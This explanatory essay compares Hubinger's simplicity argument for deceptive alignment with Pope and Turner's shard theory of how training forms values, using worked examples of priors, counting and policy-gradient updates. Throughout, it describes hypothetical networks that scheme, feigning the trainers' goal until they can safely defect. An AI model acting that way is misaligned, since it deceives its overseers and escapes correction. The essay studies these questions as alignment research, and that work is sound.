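# Shard theory and the simplicity argument: whether training gives AI systems a separable goal

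## The question: where a trained network keeps its goals

Shard theory and the simplicity argument are rival accounts of what an AI system ends up aiming at after training. Both concern neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure finds parameter values that produce good behaviour, but it doesn't specify what kind of mechanism inside the network produces that behaviour. The dispute is about this mechanism, particularly whether a network's goal is stored separately from its capabilities or develops together with them.

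A basic chess program's goal has its own place in the code. The program works through its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies and so on, then picks the move that leads to the best-scoring position. One line of code defines the score as plus one for giving checkmate and minus one for receiving it. Swapping the signs makes the same program try to get itself checkmated, just as skillfully, because the rules and the search stay the same.

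No such edit exists for a person who loves to cook. The cook tastes a sauce, finds it flat and reaches for a lemon. Disliking flatness and enjoying catching butter just before it burns are part of how the cook knows what to do next. A cook who stopped caring would lose much of that competence too. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives another example. Bob, a soft-hearted animal rights advocate, takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. Fred, who is equally clever and fit, loves the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion interferes however hard he tries.

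The question is whether a trained network is more like the chess program or the cook. A network like the chess program could in principle behave well throughout training for the sake of an unrelated goal, and the trainers could learn nothing about that goal from its good behaviour. If the network is more like the cook, a different goal would need different habits and patterns of attention, and would probably show up in its performance.

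### Policy, planner and goal slot

A policy is the function that maps what an agent observes to its actions. Here, the policy is the neural network. Reward is the score that the training setup gives to the agent's behaviour, though Carlsmith uses the word more broadly for any feedback signal that training uses to update a model. Gradient descent calculates which small adjustment to each parameter would have improved the score, makes all those adjustments at once, and repeats the process many times.

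Reward acts on the network from outside, and nothing guarantees that the network will pursue it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary maze game. Trainers reward an agent for reaching the door, and every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things therefore earn the same reward in training. They behave differently only after training, in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

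On the usual picture, an agent needs three parts to "head for" something in the strong sense that the chess program does. A world model predicts what is true and what would follow from an action. In the chess program, this is the rules of the game plus some assumption about how the opponent will reply. A planner finds actions that lead to a given outcome. A goal slot is a separate component that stores what the planner aims at, and that one can change without changing the planner. In the chess program, this is the line of code with the plus one and the minus one.

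The second half of that definition is the more restrictive, because almost any capable network will contain some representation of doors, money, or what its trainers want. That representation fills a goal slot only if swapping it for another would make the same planner pursue something else.

In the most formal versions of the picture, the slot holds a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. If dollars measured utility, the agent would turn down a guaranteed $10 for an even chance of $100 or nothing, because the gamble is worth $50 on average.

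Carlsmith calls a system "cleanly" goal-directed if it divides neatly into a goal slot and an engine. A "messy" system gets its apparent purpose from a mix of local heuristics, impulses and desires, so what it wants can't be sharply separated from what it is good at. Systems can fall anywhere between the two, and Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can reason their way through an arbitrary new task, often well enough on the first attempt, which suggests some kind of general planner. But they also grab a cookie as they pass the jar without deciding to. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, but the same instincts would mislead that trader in the crypto market.

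Watching a system from outside won't necessarily show where on the spectrum it falls. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no such search, because its designer did any optimising beforehand. Two networks could act alike on every training example even though only one of them is an optimizer by this definition.

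### Description length and the simplicity prior

The dispute also depends on a measure of complexity called description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify something in a chosen language. For a computer program, this is the length of the code. For a neural network, one can imagine rewriting the algorithm it implements as the shortest possible ordinary program and counting that program's bits.

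A simplicity prior is a probability distribution that gives more weight to things with shorter descriptions. It is called a prior because it applies before any evidence. In the standard version, a program of K bits gets weight proportional to 2<sup>−K</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, offer a homely case to try this on. Someone walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 and expects the next to be 4, although a street that used only 1 and the prime numbers would continue with 5. Suppose, with invented lengths, that the ordinary rule takes 10 bits to write down and the prime rule takes 13:

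- ordinary numbering: 2<sup>−10</sup> = 1/1,024
- prime numbering: 2<sup>−13</sup> = 1/8,192

Both rules fit the three houses perfectly, so the odds between them remain the prior odds, which are eight to one in favour of the ordinary rule. If these were the only two candidates, the walker should expect a 4 with probability 8/9.

The odds depend only on the three-bit difference, so they would still be eight to one if both programs contained the same extra million bits of code. In the simplicity argument, the world model and the planner correspond to the shared million bits, and the goal to the remaining bits.

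Measuring simplicity by program length in a chosen language has a problem, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The usual defence is that any general-purpose language can imitate any other with the help of a fixed translator, so switching languages changes lengths by at most a constant. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, is unsure when that constant can safely be ignored, and the worry seems fair. A translator of a few hundred bits is negligible next to a program of a billion bits, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two goals that differ by ten bits. Carlsmith prefers to count roughly how many parameters the network uses for an algorithm. This measure is less precise, but it ties simplicity to a resource that gradient descent actually has to work with.

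The claim is only that gradient descent has a bias similar to a simplicity prior, not that it calculates one. Hubinger and colleagues think that almost any training procedure would show some such bias, and cite evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their data even without an explicit penalty for complexity. It is much less clear how strong the bias is and what exactly counts as simple under it.

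### Where the dispute came from

Ray Solomonoff developed the idea of weighting programs by their length in the 1960s, as part of a general theory of prediction. Solomonoff induction considers every possible program, discards those that contradict the data so far, and averages the predictions of the rest according to the simplicity prior. No computer can carry this out in full, but in theory it predicts very well. A result that Rathmanner and Hutter present implies that if a K-bit program generates the sequence, the probability that the method gives to wrong continuations, summed over the whole infinite future, stays below about 0.69K. But some of the short programs might contain agents that would distort the predictions. Mark Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a few simple laws can specify a whole universe, that agents with preferences could arise inside it, and that these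 agents would have reason to tamper with the predictions. Hubinger and colleagues applied a version of this worry to machine learning in 2019, citing an earlier post on the same prior by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They reasoned that if training favors compact solutions, it may find a program that itself searches, since a general method for solving mazes takes fewer bits to write down than the list of turns through one long maze. They called such a learned searcher a mesa-optimizer, and stressed that training selects its objective only through its performance. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger said that once a model selects among many options by some criterion, that criterion "has become an objective of sorts".

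### Where the positions part

There are three positions on where a trained network keeps its goals. The first is the simplicity argument, which Hubinger set out in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (posted as evhub, 2022). Capable networks all need much the same world model and planner, he argues, so a preference for short descriptions will often favour the simplest goal, however arbitrary. The second is shard theory, which Pope, Turner and colleagues developed in the series *Shard Theory* (2022). They argue that reinforcement builds many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain contexts, rather than a single utility function stored in one place. The third is that agents that become capable enough also become coherent, whatever mix of influences they started with, meaning that one fixed utility function could account for all their choices.

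Shard theory began as an account of how human values form in the brain, and *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from CHAI, the research centre where Alex Turner was then a postdoc, presents it that way. The Alignment Forum's reference entry, *Shard Theory*, describes a wider research programme on how the details of training shape the values of artificial agents. An account of brains may not apply to artificial networks, though all sides in this debate use human examples when those examples support their case.

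The simplicity argument requires something like a goal slot, since it compares networks that differ in their goals and in little else. Hubinger does not think real models will necessarily look like this, but he offers the three-part division as a simplified picture whose conclusions should carry over to them. Hardly anyone denies that networks are messy, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the conclusion still holds for messy networks. Even in chess programs, the goal is harder to separate than the one-line edit suggests. By 2019 the best ones combined hand-written search with learned heuristics, and heuristics learned from games played to win would work poorly in a program meant to lose.

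Suppose a network has a separate slot for its goal. Whether an arbitrary goal is simpler than the one its trainers want then depends on whether one counts the bits needed to describe the whole concept or only those needed to pick it out. "Maximise paperclips" looks shorter than a full account of what the trainers want. But a capable network has to understand what they want in order to do well in training, so it may need very few extra bits to aim at it.

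If training does produce a patchwork of contextual values, it might not stay one. The *Shard Theory* entry allows that shards in a large network could be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another, and they might settle on a compromise that looks much like a single goal. Another Alignment Forum post, *Broad picture of human values*, takes its central insights from shard theory but concludes that one stable utility function underlies human behaviour. On the other side of the debate, Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search is enough to produce coherent objectives. They call the assumption reasonable but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

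## How a preference for simplicity could favour arbitrary goals

Hubinger starts by guessing that developers will eventually train networks in environments so varied that a network can't score well without fully understanding what its trainers want. If a network relied on a rough substitute for the intended goal, the trainers would look for cases where the substitute fails and add them to the training. Any network that still scored perfectly at the end would understand the intended goal. But Hubinger points out that a network could understand the goal and score perfectly without having it as its own goal.

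When several solutions fit the training data equally well, the outcome depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to find some kinds of solution rather than others. Hubinger borrows an example from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and then has to sort the same shapes with the colours swapped. It could sort by shape or colour, and it consistently sorts by colour. Alex Turner replied in the comments that the data may explain such results better than simplicity does. For instance, image networks often rely on texture because researchers crop the training pictures so tightly that whole shapes rarely appear.

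The argument also assumes low path dependence, meaning that the result of training depends little on the order in which the network learns things. Different training runs then all end up at much the same solution, which is roughly the simplest one that fits the training data. Hubinger leans slightly towards this view, partly because of grokking, in which a small network learning arithmetic performs poorly for a long time and then converges on exactly the right algorithm. But researchers who trained copies of the language model BERT on the same data found that some copies handled new tasks very differently from others. Hubinger has a separate argument, which doesn't rely on description length, for the case where order matters.

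### Three networks that behave equally well

Hubinger sorts the well-behaved networks into three classes, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. Suppose God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it says, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather be doing mathematics, but he follows it because he is afraid of hell.

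An internally aligned network is like Jesus, with the intended goal itself in its goal slot. A corrigibly aligned network, meaning one that is open to correction, is like Luther. Its slot holds a pointer, in effect an instruction to find out what the trainers want and do that. A deceptively aligned network is like Pascal. Its slot holds some unrelated long-term goal, such as having as many gold coins as possible over all time. The network works out that training will change it if it misbehaves, so it does what the trainers want until it can safely stop. The goal has to be long-term because a network that cared only about its current task would gain nothing by waiting.

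To compare the classes, Hubinger adds up three quantities:

total complexity = world model + planner + goal

Hubinger argues that the first two are much the same for every capable network, so the comparison depends on the goal. The internally aligned network needs a complete description of what the trainers want. The corrigibly aligned network can use a shorter description, but its pointer has to pick out the right thing in every case, much as Luther has to know which book is the Bible. The deceptively aligned network can have any long-term goal, including the simplest. If the trainers want something more complicated, the intended goal takes more bits to describe, and the pointer may too, but the arbitrary goal doesn't. Hubinger concludes that a preference for simplicity favours deception once the intended goal is complicated enough.

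Whether real networks divide up this neatly is a dispute of its own, but suppose for now that they do. Some invented numbers show how much the argument could then deliver:

- world model and planner: 2,000 bits in either network
- intended goal: 60 bits, for a total of 2,060
- arbitrary goal: 10 bits, for a total of 2,010

A strict simplicity prior therefore favours the arbitrary goal by 2<sup>50</sup> to one, or about 10<sup>15</sup> to one. As with the house numbers, the data can't change these odds. Even if someone had independent grounds for thinking the intended goal a million times likelier, the odds against it would still be about a billion to one.

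### Counting goals and weighing them

Hubinger also gives a quicker version of the argument, which counts the networks in each class. There is essentially one Jesus, a few possible Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals, since a Pascal can care about almost anything. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explained why this is the same argument, even though it compares the number of goals instead of their length, in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope.

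Byrnes imagines a goal written into a program as a sentence. In the counting version of the argument, a list that runs "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on is much longer than a list containing only "the goal is helpfulness". In the simplicity version, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". If the program stops after "the goal is", the computer treats whatever stray bits come next in its memory as the goal.

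Suppose every program in the example sits in a memory of 2,100 bits, and the computer ignores any bits left over after the program ends. The network with the intended goal uses 2,060 bits, leaving 40 spare bits, so 2<sup>40</sup> ways of filling the memory produce it. The network with the arbitrary goal leaves 90 spare bits, so 2<sup>90</sup> ways produce it. Counting these ways therefore favours the arbitrary goal by a factor of 2<sup>50</sup>, the same ratio that the simplicity prior gave.

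Byrnes adds that it makes little difference whether training finds the simplest goal or a random one. The simplest might be something like "blackness", and an AI system that wanted as much blackness as possible would be badly misaligned.

### Would counting also predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope object that the same counting argument would show that training nearly always produces networks that overfit, which is known to be false. A network that generalises has to give the right answers to problems it has never seen, while one that overfits has memorised its training problems and can give any answers to the rest. Many more possible networks fit the second description than the first, so counting them would lead us to expect overfitting.

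Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which makes 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> possible functions from pairs to sums, or about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>. The network trains on only 992 problems. About 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions answer all 992 correctly, but nearly all of them are useless on the rest, where a typical one would get about 5,000 of roughly 100 million problems right by luck. Yet networks trained on this task do learn to add numbers they haven't seen. Wider networks usually generalise better, even though they can represent more bad functions.

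Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or parameter settings that produce functions, rather than the functions themselves (complete tables of inputs and outputs). A great many programs draw a straight line, including the shortest one with any amount of junk added to the end, so a function with a short description should be counted far more than once.

The addition example supports this reply. Picking one answer out of 19,999 takes about 14.3 bits, so a program that memorises the training set needs roughly 14,200 bits to store its 992 answers. Its answers to other problems can be arbitrary, so they add no length. A program that adds doesn't need to store any answers. Even if the rule for addition took 1,000 bits, which is probably more than it needs, that program would be about 13,000 bits shorter. A second parody in the essay counts an overfitting network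 as simple because it can output a constant for every problem outside the training set. The same arithmetic answers this parody, since the network would still have to store the 992 answers.

There is also direct evidence that networks which generalise take up more of the space of possible parameter settings. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated how much of this space produces almost exactly the same behaviour as a given trained network. They compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to do well on its training images and badly on others. The poisoned network occupied the smaller region.

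A memorising network has to store the answer to each training problem, so its description grows with the training set. A deceptively aligned network's description doesn't grow this way, because the network works out the right behaviour each time from a single goal. Byrnes makes this point when he says that every long-term goal is compatible with all the training problems, because the best way to serve any such goal is to behave as training requires. This applies only to a network that can plan that far ahead. Byrnes accepts that we can learn almost nothing about simple game-playing agents from the counting argument, and doubts that it fits leading language models very well either.

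So the parody doesn't defeat the simplicity argument, but Hubinger's reply makes the argument harder to complete. Critics pointed out that "there is only one Jesus" makes no sense as a count of parameter settings, since many settings compute the same function. If the claim is that more settings produce deceptive networks than honest ones, it is empirical and could be false. Hubinger has said that the talk was a high-level sketch, and that one should use the prior closest to real deep learning that is still simple enough to reason about. Nobody has yet done the count for such a prior.

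Without that, counting depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Belrose and Pope trace the problem to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes are equally likely unless there is some reason to favour one. They cite Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The answer depends on how the chord is drawn. It is 1/3 if one joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

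Defenders of counting can answer that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of possible goals, however one divided them up. That may well be true, but a small share of the possibilities implies a small probability only if the selection process is more or less indifferent between them. Presumably only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could build an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs because they were useful.

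Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a network to scheme and still score well, so the possibility deserves to be taken seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope think this fails for the same reason as the strict version. But the looser version claims much less, and it would also have been sensible to take overfitting seriously before anyone knew whether large networks overfit.

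### How many bits an arbitrary goal saves

The 50-bit saving in the example assumed that the intended goal takes 60 bits to write down. Robert Kirk, in a comment on Hubinger's post, argues that this counts most of those bits twice. A deceptively aligned network has to know what the trainers want in order to pretend to want it, so its world model must contain a full specification of the intended goal, along with a pointer that lets the planner aim at it when pretending is useful. If this makes the world model more complex, the deceptive network loses part of its advantage. If every network has the specification anyway, the internally aligned network can put the same pointer in its goal slot instead of writing the goal out again.

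Suppose that such a pointer takes 12 bits, which is again an invented number. The arbitrary goal's advantage then shrinks from 50 bits to two, and the odds in its favour fall from about 10<sup>15</sup>:1 to 4:1.

Hubinger had already answered a similar question from the audience by distinguishing a network's weights, the parameters that stay fixed while it runs, from its activations, the temporary values it calculates along the way. A deceptive network doesn't need the intended goal written in its weights, because it can work out each time what the trainers would want. This takes more computation but doesn't make the network's description longer. The distinction is fair, but it seems to help the honest network too. If the weights contain a reliable method for working out what the trainers want, a corrigibly aligned network can use the result as its goal. Hubinger thinks that specifying the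 right thing to point at also adds description length, and the two sides mainly disagree about this.

Carlsmith has tried to estimate the most parameters a simpler goal could save, starting with the case where a network has to store the whole concept again in its goal slot. GPT-4 has something like a trillion parameters and seems to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness. If at most 1% of those parameters represent concepts of that complexity, and the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes at most about a million parameters on average. Replacing an average one with a goal that took a single parameter would therefore save at most about 999,999 parameters, or a millionth of the network.

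If the network only has to point to a concept it already has, the saving is much smaller. Carlsmith imagines a world model with 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, each of which could become a goal. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so an efficient system of pointers needs at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter and the pointer to the intended goal is about average length, an arbitrary goal saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

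It is also not obvious that simpler concepts have shorter pointers. "Pleasure" may be a simpler concept than *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, but the instruction "go for that" is equally short for both. The lengths would differ if the network stored its concepts in order of simplicity, like entries in a database. With pleasure at position 15 and *wabi-sabi* at position 125,355, the pointers would take about 4 and 17 bits. Carlsmith doesn't think we should rely much on this picture. The strongest version of the argument he finds is that some concepts are probably easier than others to turn into goals, for whatever reason, and that deception widens the range of concepts that training could turn into goals.

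A deceptive network also has to reason about when to play along and when to stop, and Carlsmith thinks this could take extra parameters outside the goal slot. Kirk doubts that turning a short-term goal into a long-term one is always a simple change. The intended goal may not be complicated, either. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger and others have described accurate next-word prediction as a goal about as simple as the simplest long-term ones.

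### How strongly training favours short descriptions

A 50-bit difference can have almost no effect or an overwhelming one, depending on why training favours simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other work, and so improves the score. If so, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion would barely help. The other possibility is that gradient descent behaves as if it drew networks from a simplicity prior. Then only the 50-bit difference matters, regardless of the network's size.

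Training could also have a simplicity bias weaker than the strict prior. The table shows how much difference a saving of 50 bits would make at different strengths of this bias.

| Weight of a network that takes K bits to describe | Odds in favour of the simpler goal |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>−K</sup> (the strict prior) | about 10<sup>15</sup> to 1 |
| 2<sup>−K/2</sup> | about 34 million to 1 |
| 2<sup>−K/10</sup> | 32 to 1 |
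| 2<sup>−K/100</sup> | about 1.4 to 1 |

For very small networks, the strict prior fits surprisingly well. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers set a network's parameters at random and looked at which true-or-false function it computed. The probability of each function roughly followed 2<sup>−K</sup>, with K estimated by a standard compression algorithm. But the discussion is sceptical that the network can therefore stand in for Solomonoff's universal prior, since a compression algorithm is only one of many possible measures of simplicity. Researchers can also weaken the bias towards simplicity by changing how they set the random parameters, and the networks then generalise worse. A commentary from the University of Oxford adds that simplicity is too broad to explain why some network designs beat others on particular data, so other biases must matter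 too.

Those results describe random networks, but the simplicity argument depends on trained networks following the same pattern. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, using small image classifiers whose weights could only be 1 or −1. They estimated how accurately a typical setting of the weights that gets every training image right would classify new images, and compared this with the accuracy of a network trained by gradient descent. With 30 handwritten digits to learn from, the typical setting scored 28.5% on new digits and the trained network scored 58.7%. With 600, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. On pictures of clothing, the gap shrank from 27 percentage points to 9.

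So as the data grows, the network gradient descent finds looks more like a random draw from those that fit the data, though the gap for one network widened between 300 and 600 digits. These networks had at most about 150,000 weights, so the result may not carry over to systems millions of times larger.

Even a close match at large scale might not be precise enough to settle a question about 50 bits. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance that random parameters would behave like Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters. They got about one in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>, or about 1.2 billion bits. A 50-bit saving would change that exponent by 15. The simplest version of their method usually gives answers millions of orders of magnitude too small, and they don't know how accurate their improved version is. They hope such measurements will one day help detect scheming, but they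 can't yet measure differences anywhere near as small as 50 bits.

Mathematical results have a similar limitation. Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that weight decay is closely related to a preference for short programs. The proof covers only networks that apply the same layers repeatedly with limited numerical precision. For these networks, the smallest total weight that can compute a function grows in proportion to K/log K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that function.

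The theorem is about the ratio of the two quantities as K becomes very large, so it allows errors much bigger than 50 bits. It also describes only the best possible network, which gradient descent may never find. The odds of 10<sup>15</sup> to one depend on the probability distribution over weights, and Musat thinks it unlikely that the usual distributions match the simplicity prior as a whole.

Carlsmith suggests also checking the argument against the goals it predicts. If training favours the simplest long-term goal and the order of learning doesn't matter, a network trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, even though hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and most stories about scheming involve goals with some link to training, such as getting gold things. Concepts that mattered in training may be easier to turn into goals,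 but that would also make the intended goal easier to adopt, because it mattered more in training than almost anything else.

People reach very different conclusions because there is so little evidence of how strong the bias is. Hubinger estimated a roughly 90% chance that reinforcement learning in complex environments would eventually produce deceptive alignment if developers kept scaling it up. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

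### The cost of extra reasoning

Training might also favour speed. An internally aligned network can pursue its goal directly, while a deceptively aligned one first has to work out that its goal is gold coins, that cooperating now will get it more of them later, and that cooperating means doing what the trainers want. Hubinger accepts that this makes deceptive networks slower, and calls the disadvantage a source of real hope, though not a great one.

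Hubinger is pessimistic because a strong preference for speed would probably make AI systems worse. His evidence is a pattern called double descent, seen in models that translate between languages. As the models get bigger, their errors on new text fall, then rise, then fall again. Errors peak around the size where a model is just big enough to fit its training data perfectly, so developers who insisted on the smallest network that fits would get about the worst one available. Hubinger thinks this happens because the real world follows something like a simplicity prior rather than a speed prior, and he therefore expects competition to push developers towards simplicity.

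This evidence is less direct than it looks, because the experiment varied the size of the network, whereas a deceptive network needs more steps of reasoning at the same size. The link between simplicity and good generalisation is also less secure than Hubinger's explanation requires. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory proved such a link for whole classes of models, but newer accounts apply the idea to individual networks without an equivalent proof.

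Belrose and Pope think the structure of networks makes deception harder still. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that it is no longer under control. Byrnes agrees that the difficulty of deception counts against it, but thinks the effect might be infinitesimal in systems powerful enough to worry about.

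The extra reasoning would matter much more if it ever caused mistakes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest message that describes both the model and the data. The model's description is counted only once, but a model that predicts badly makes the message longer with every training example. They tested this on networks that had to classify handwritten digits as below or above five. The colour of the digit was an easy but unreliable clue, shape was harder to use but more reliable, and small watermarks gave the best clue but required memorising many patterns. With more training data, the networks switched from simpler clues to more complicated ones, as the theory predicts.

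By the same reasoning, a deceptive network that fits the data perfectly keeps its 50-bit advantage however much training it gets. But if reasoning by way of gold coins occasionally caused mistakes that worsened its fit by an average of a thousandth of a bit per training example, the whole advantage would be gone after 50,000 examples. Hubinger instead expects a deceptive network to fit the data better than an honest one with a slightly wrong goal, because only the deceptive one has a reason to use everything it knows about what the trainers want.

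## Shard theory: how reinforcement produces context-dependent values

Hubinger's argument compares finished networks and includes little about how training builds them. In *The shard theory of human values*, an essay posted in September 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner instead start with how a single reward changes the learner that receives it, using the example of a baby who learns to like juice.

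The essay makes three assumptions about the brain. First, most of it starts out close to random, so the genome can't directly specify a desire for juice. Second, the brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next, which builds a world model. Third, it learns by reinforcement. The genome does specify some simple circuits that produce reward, such as one that responds to sugar. Credit assignment then identifies the thoughts and actions that led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations.

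### From a reflex to a plan

At first, the baby has almost no world model. A pouch of juice happens to be in front of it, and it grabs the pouch, drinks and tastes sugar. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the grab. The baby now has something close to a reflex to grab a juice pouch in front of it and drink. This reflex does nothing when no pouch is in view.

Later, the baby's world model can represent things that are out of sight, including a juice pouch behind the baby. The baby happens to turn round, sees the pouch, and grabs it by the old reflex. This time the reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab. Because the world model was active when the baby turned, the baby learns to turn round when the model represents juice behind it.

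Once the baby can plan, its juice computations influence the planner, which Pope and Turner describe as bidding. The computations make the planner more likely to settle on plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice, and perhaps less likely to settle on plans that it predicts won't. Other computations bid for toys or for the company of adults, so the baby may waver between an interesting adult and a bottle.

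The juice computations' bids to influence the planner are also habits learned through reinforcement, rather than the result of planning by those computations. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who posts as LawrenceC, explains this in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), a summary and critique of the theory. If recalling juice has often led to plans that ended in juice, reinforcement will make that memory come up at useful moments. But there is no reason to expect the computations to draw the planner's attention to a pouch if that has never happened before.

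### What one reward strengthens

In an artificial network, one can write down exactly what a reward does. Policy-gradient methods are the usual way to train language models by reinforcement. The network gives each possible action a probability and picks one, and the training setup scores the result. In its simplest form, the update is:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of log π(action | situation)

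Here π(action | situation) is the probability the network gave to the action it took. The gradient gives the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. Reward only multiplies the gradient, so a bigger reward moves the weights further and a negative one moves them the other way. The network doesn't have to represent the reward, or even receive it as an input.

A simple example is a network that makes only one decision, whether to grab. Its three inputs are a visible pouch, blue wallpaper, and the thought that grabbing will bring reward. Each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The network adds up the weights of the inputs present to get a total z, and grabs with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). All three weights start at zero, so the probability starts at 50%.

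Suppose the network sees a pouch in a blue room, has no thought about reward, grabs the pouch, and receives a reward of 1. The gradient for each weight is the input times one minus the probability of grabbing. This gradient is 0.5 for each input that is present, so with a learning rate of 0.4, the weight of each one rises by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2.

| Input | Present? | Weight before | Weight after |
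|---|---|---|---|
| Visible pouch | Yes | 0 | 0.2 |
| Blue wallpaper | Yes | 0 | 0.2 |
| Thought of reward | No | 0 | 0 |

One reward has given the network a small tendency to grab that depends on context. The probability that it grabs is now about 60% in a blue room with a pouch, 55% in a white room with a pouch, and still 50% in a white room without one.

The wallpaper's weight rose as much as the pouch's, though the wallpaper had nothing to do with the juice. Over many rooms it would rise less than the pouch's, because a pouch is present every time grabbing is rewarded and blue wallpaper isn't. If every training room were blue, though, both weights would rise by the same amount. The weight on the thought of reward didn't change because that thought wasn't present. If it had been, its weight would also have risen by 0.2.

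In larger networks with many layers, the same update also changes how the network computes the inputs to its final decision, so a reward can help build new computations as well as strengthen old ones. Turner corrected an earlier essay on this point in November 2022.

Each update builds on the previous ones, so the order of experience can matter a great deal. Chan gives the extreme case of an agent that expects the worst of anything it hasn't tried and always takes the option that looks best. This agent will forever take the first route that earns it any reward. Hubinger's argument assumed roughly the opposite, low path dependence.

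### Shards, subshards and bids

Pope and Turner define a value as a contextual influence on decisions. A shard is a set of context-activated computations that similar past rewards strengthened. The baby's juice shard includes the grabbing reflex, the rule about turning round and the bids for juice, because reward from the sugar in juice strengthened them all. A subshard is one component of a shard, such as the grabbing reflex, that activates in certain contexts.

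These definitions group computations by the rewards that produced them. Two circuits far apart in a network could belong to the same shard if similar rewards produced them, and two neighbouring circuits that both steer towards juice could in principle belong to different shards.

In Pope and Turner's account, some shards are hardly more than reflexes and are inactive most of the time, while others take part in elaborate planning. They share one world model and one planner, whereas some other theories divide the mind into subagents that each pursue their own goal. *Shard Theory* allows sophisticated shards to negotiate with each other, which might explain why people put off things they want to do.

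Shard theory therefore includes two of the three parts of the usual picture, the world model and the planner. It replaces the third, a separable goal, with many learned influences on the planner, and the situation determines which of them are active.

Pope and Turner give no formula for combining bids. A simple one that fits their description, though it isn't theirs, is:

score of a plan = Σ gate<sub>i</sub>(context) × bid<sub>i</sub>(plan)

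The sum is over all shards. Each bid measures how strongly a shard favours or opposes the plan, and each gate is a number from 0 to 1 for how active the shard is in the current context. The planner picks the plan with the highest score.

Suppose the baby can crawl to the kitchen or stay with its father. The juice shard bids 4 for the kitchen and 0 for staying. The company shard bids −1 for the kitchen and 3 for staying.

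| Context | Juice gate | Company gate | Score for kitchen | Score for staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouch in view, father reading | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| No pouch in view, father singing | 0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 3 |

The baby's choice changes even though neither shard's bids have changed. If the gates were fixed, the sum would be a single rule for scoring plans, and that rule could go in a goal slot.

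One could still count the context as part of the outcome and call the whole formula one very large utility function. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, Pope replies that even a brick can be described this way, as maximising its compliance with the laws of physics. Since any system can be given such a description, it is of little use in predicting what the system will do.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentioned people who keep Oreos away from themselves because having the biscuits nearby makes them want to eat them. Pope replied that a person with one fixed trade-off between biscuits and fitness would gain nothing by putting the Oreos out of sight. The behaviour makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates a shard that is otherwise inactive, and if the shards active when the person thinks about diet can lead them to prevent that. Shard theory fits this behaviour well, but the example doesn't show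 that rewards built those influences in the way the theory describes.

### Does a trained agent want reward?

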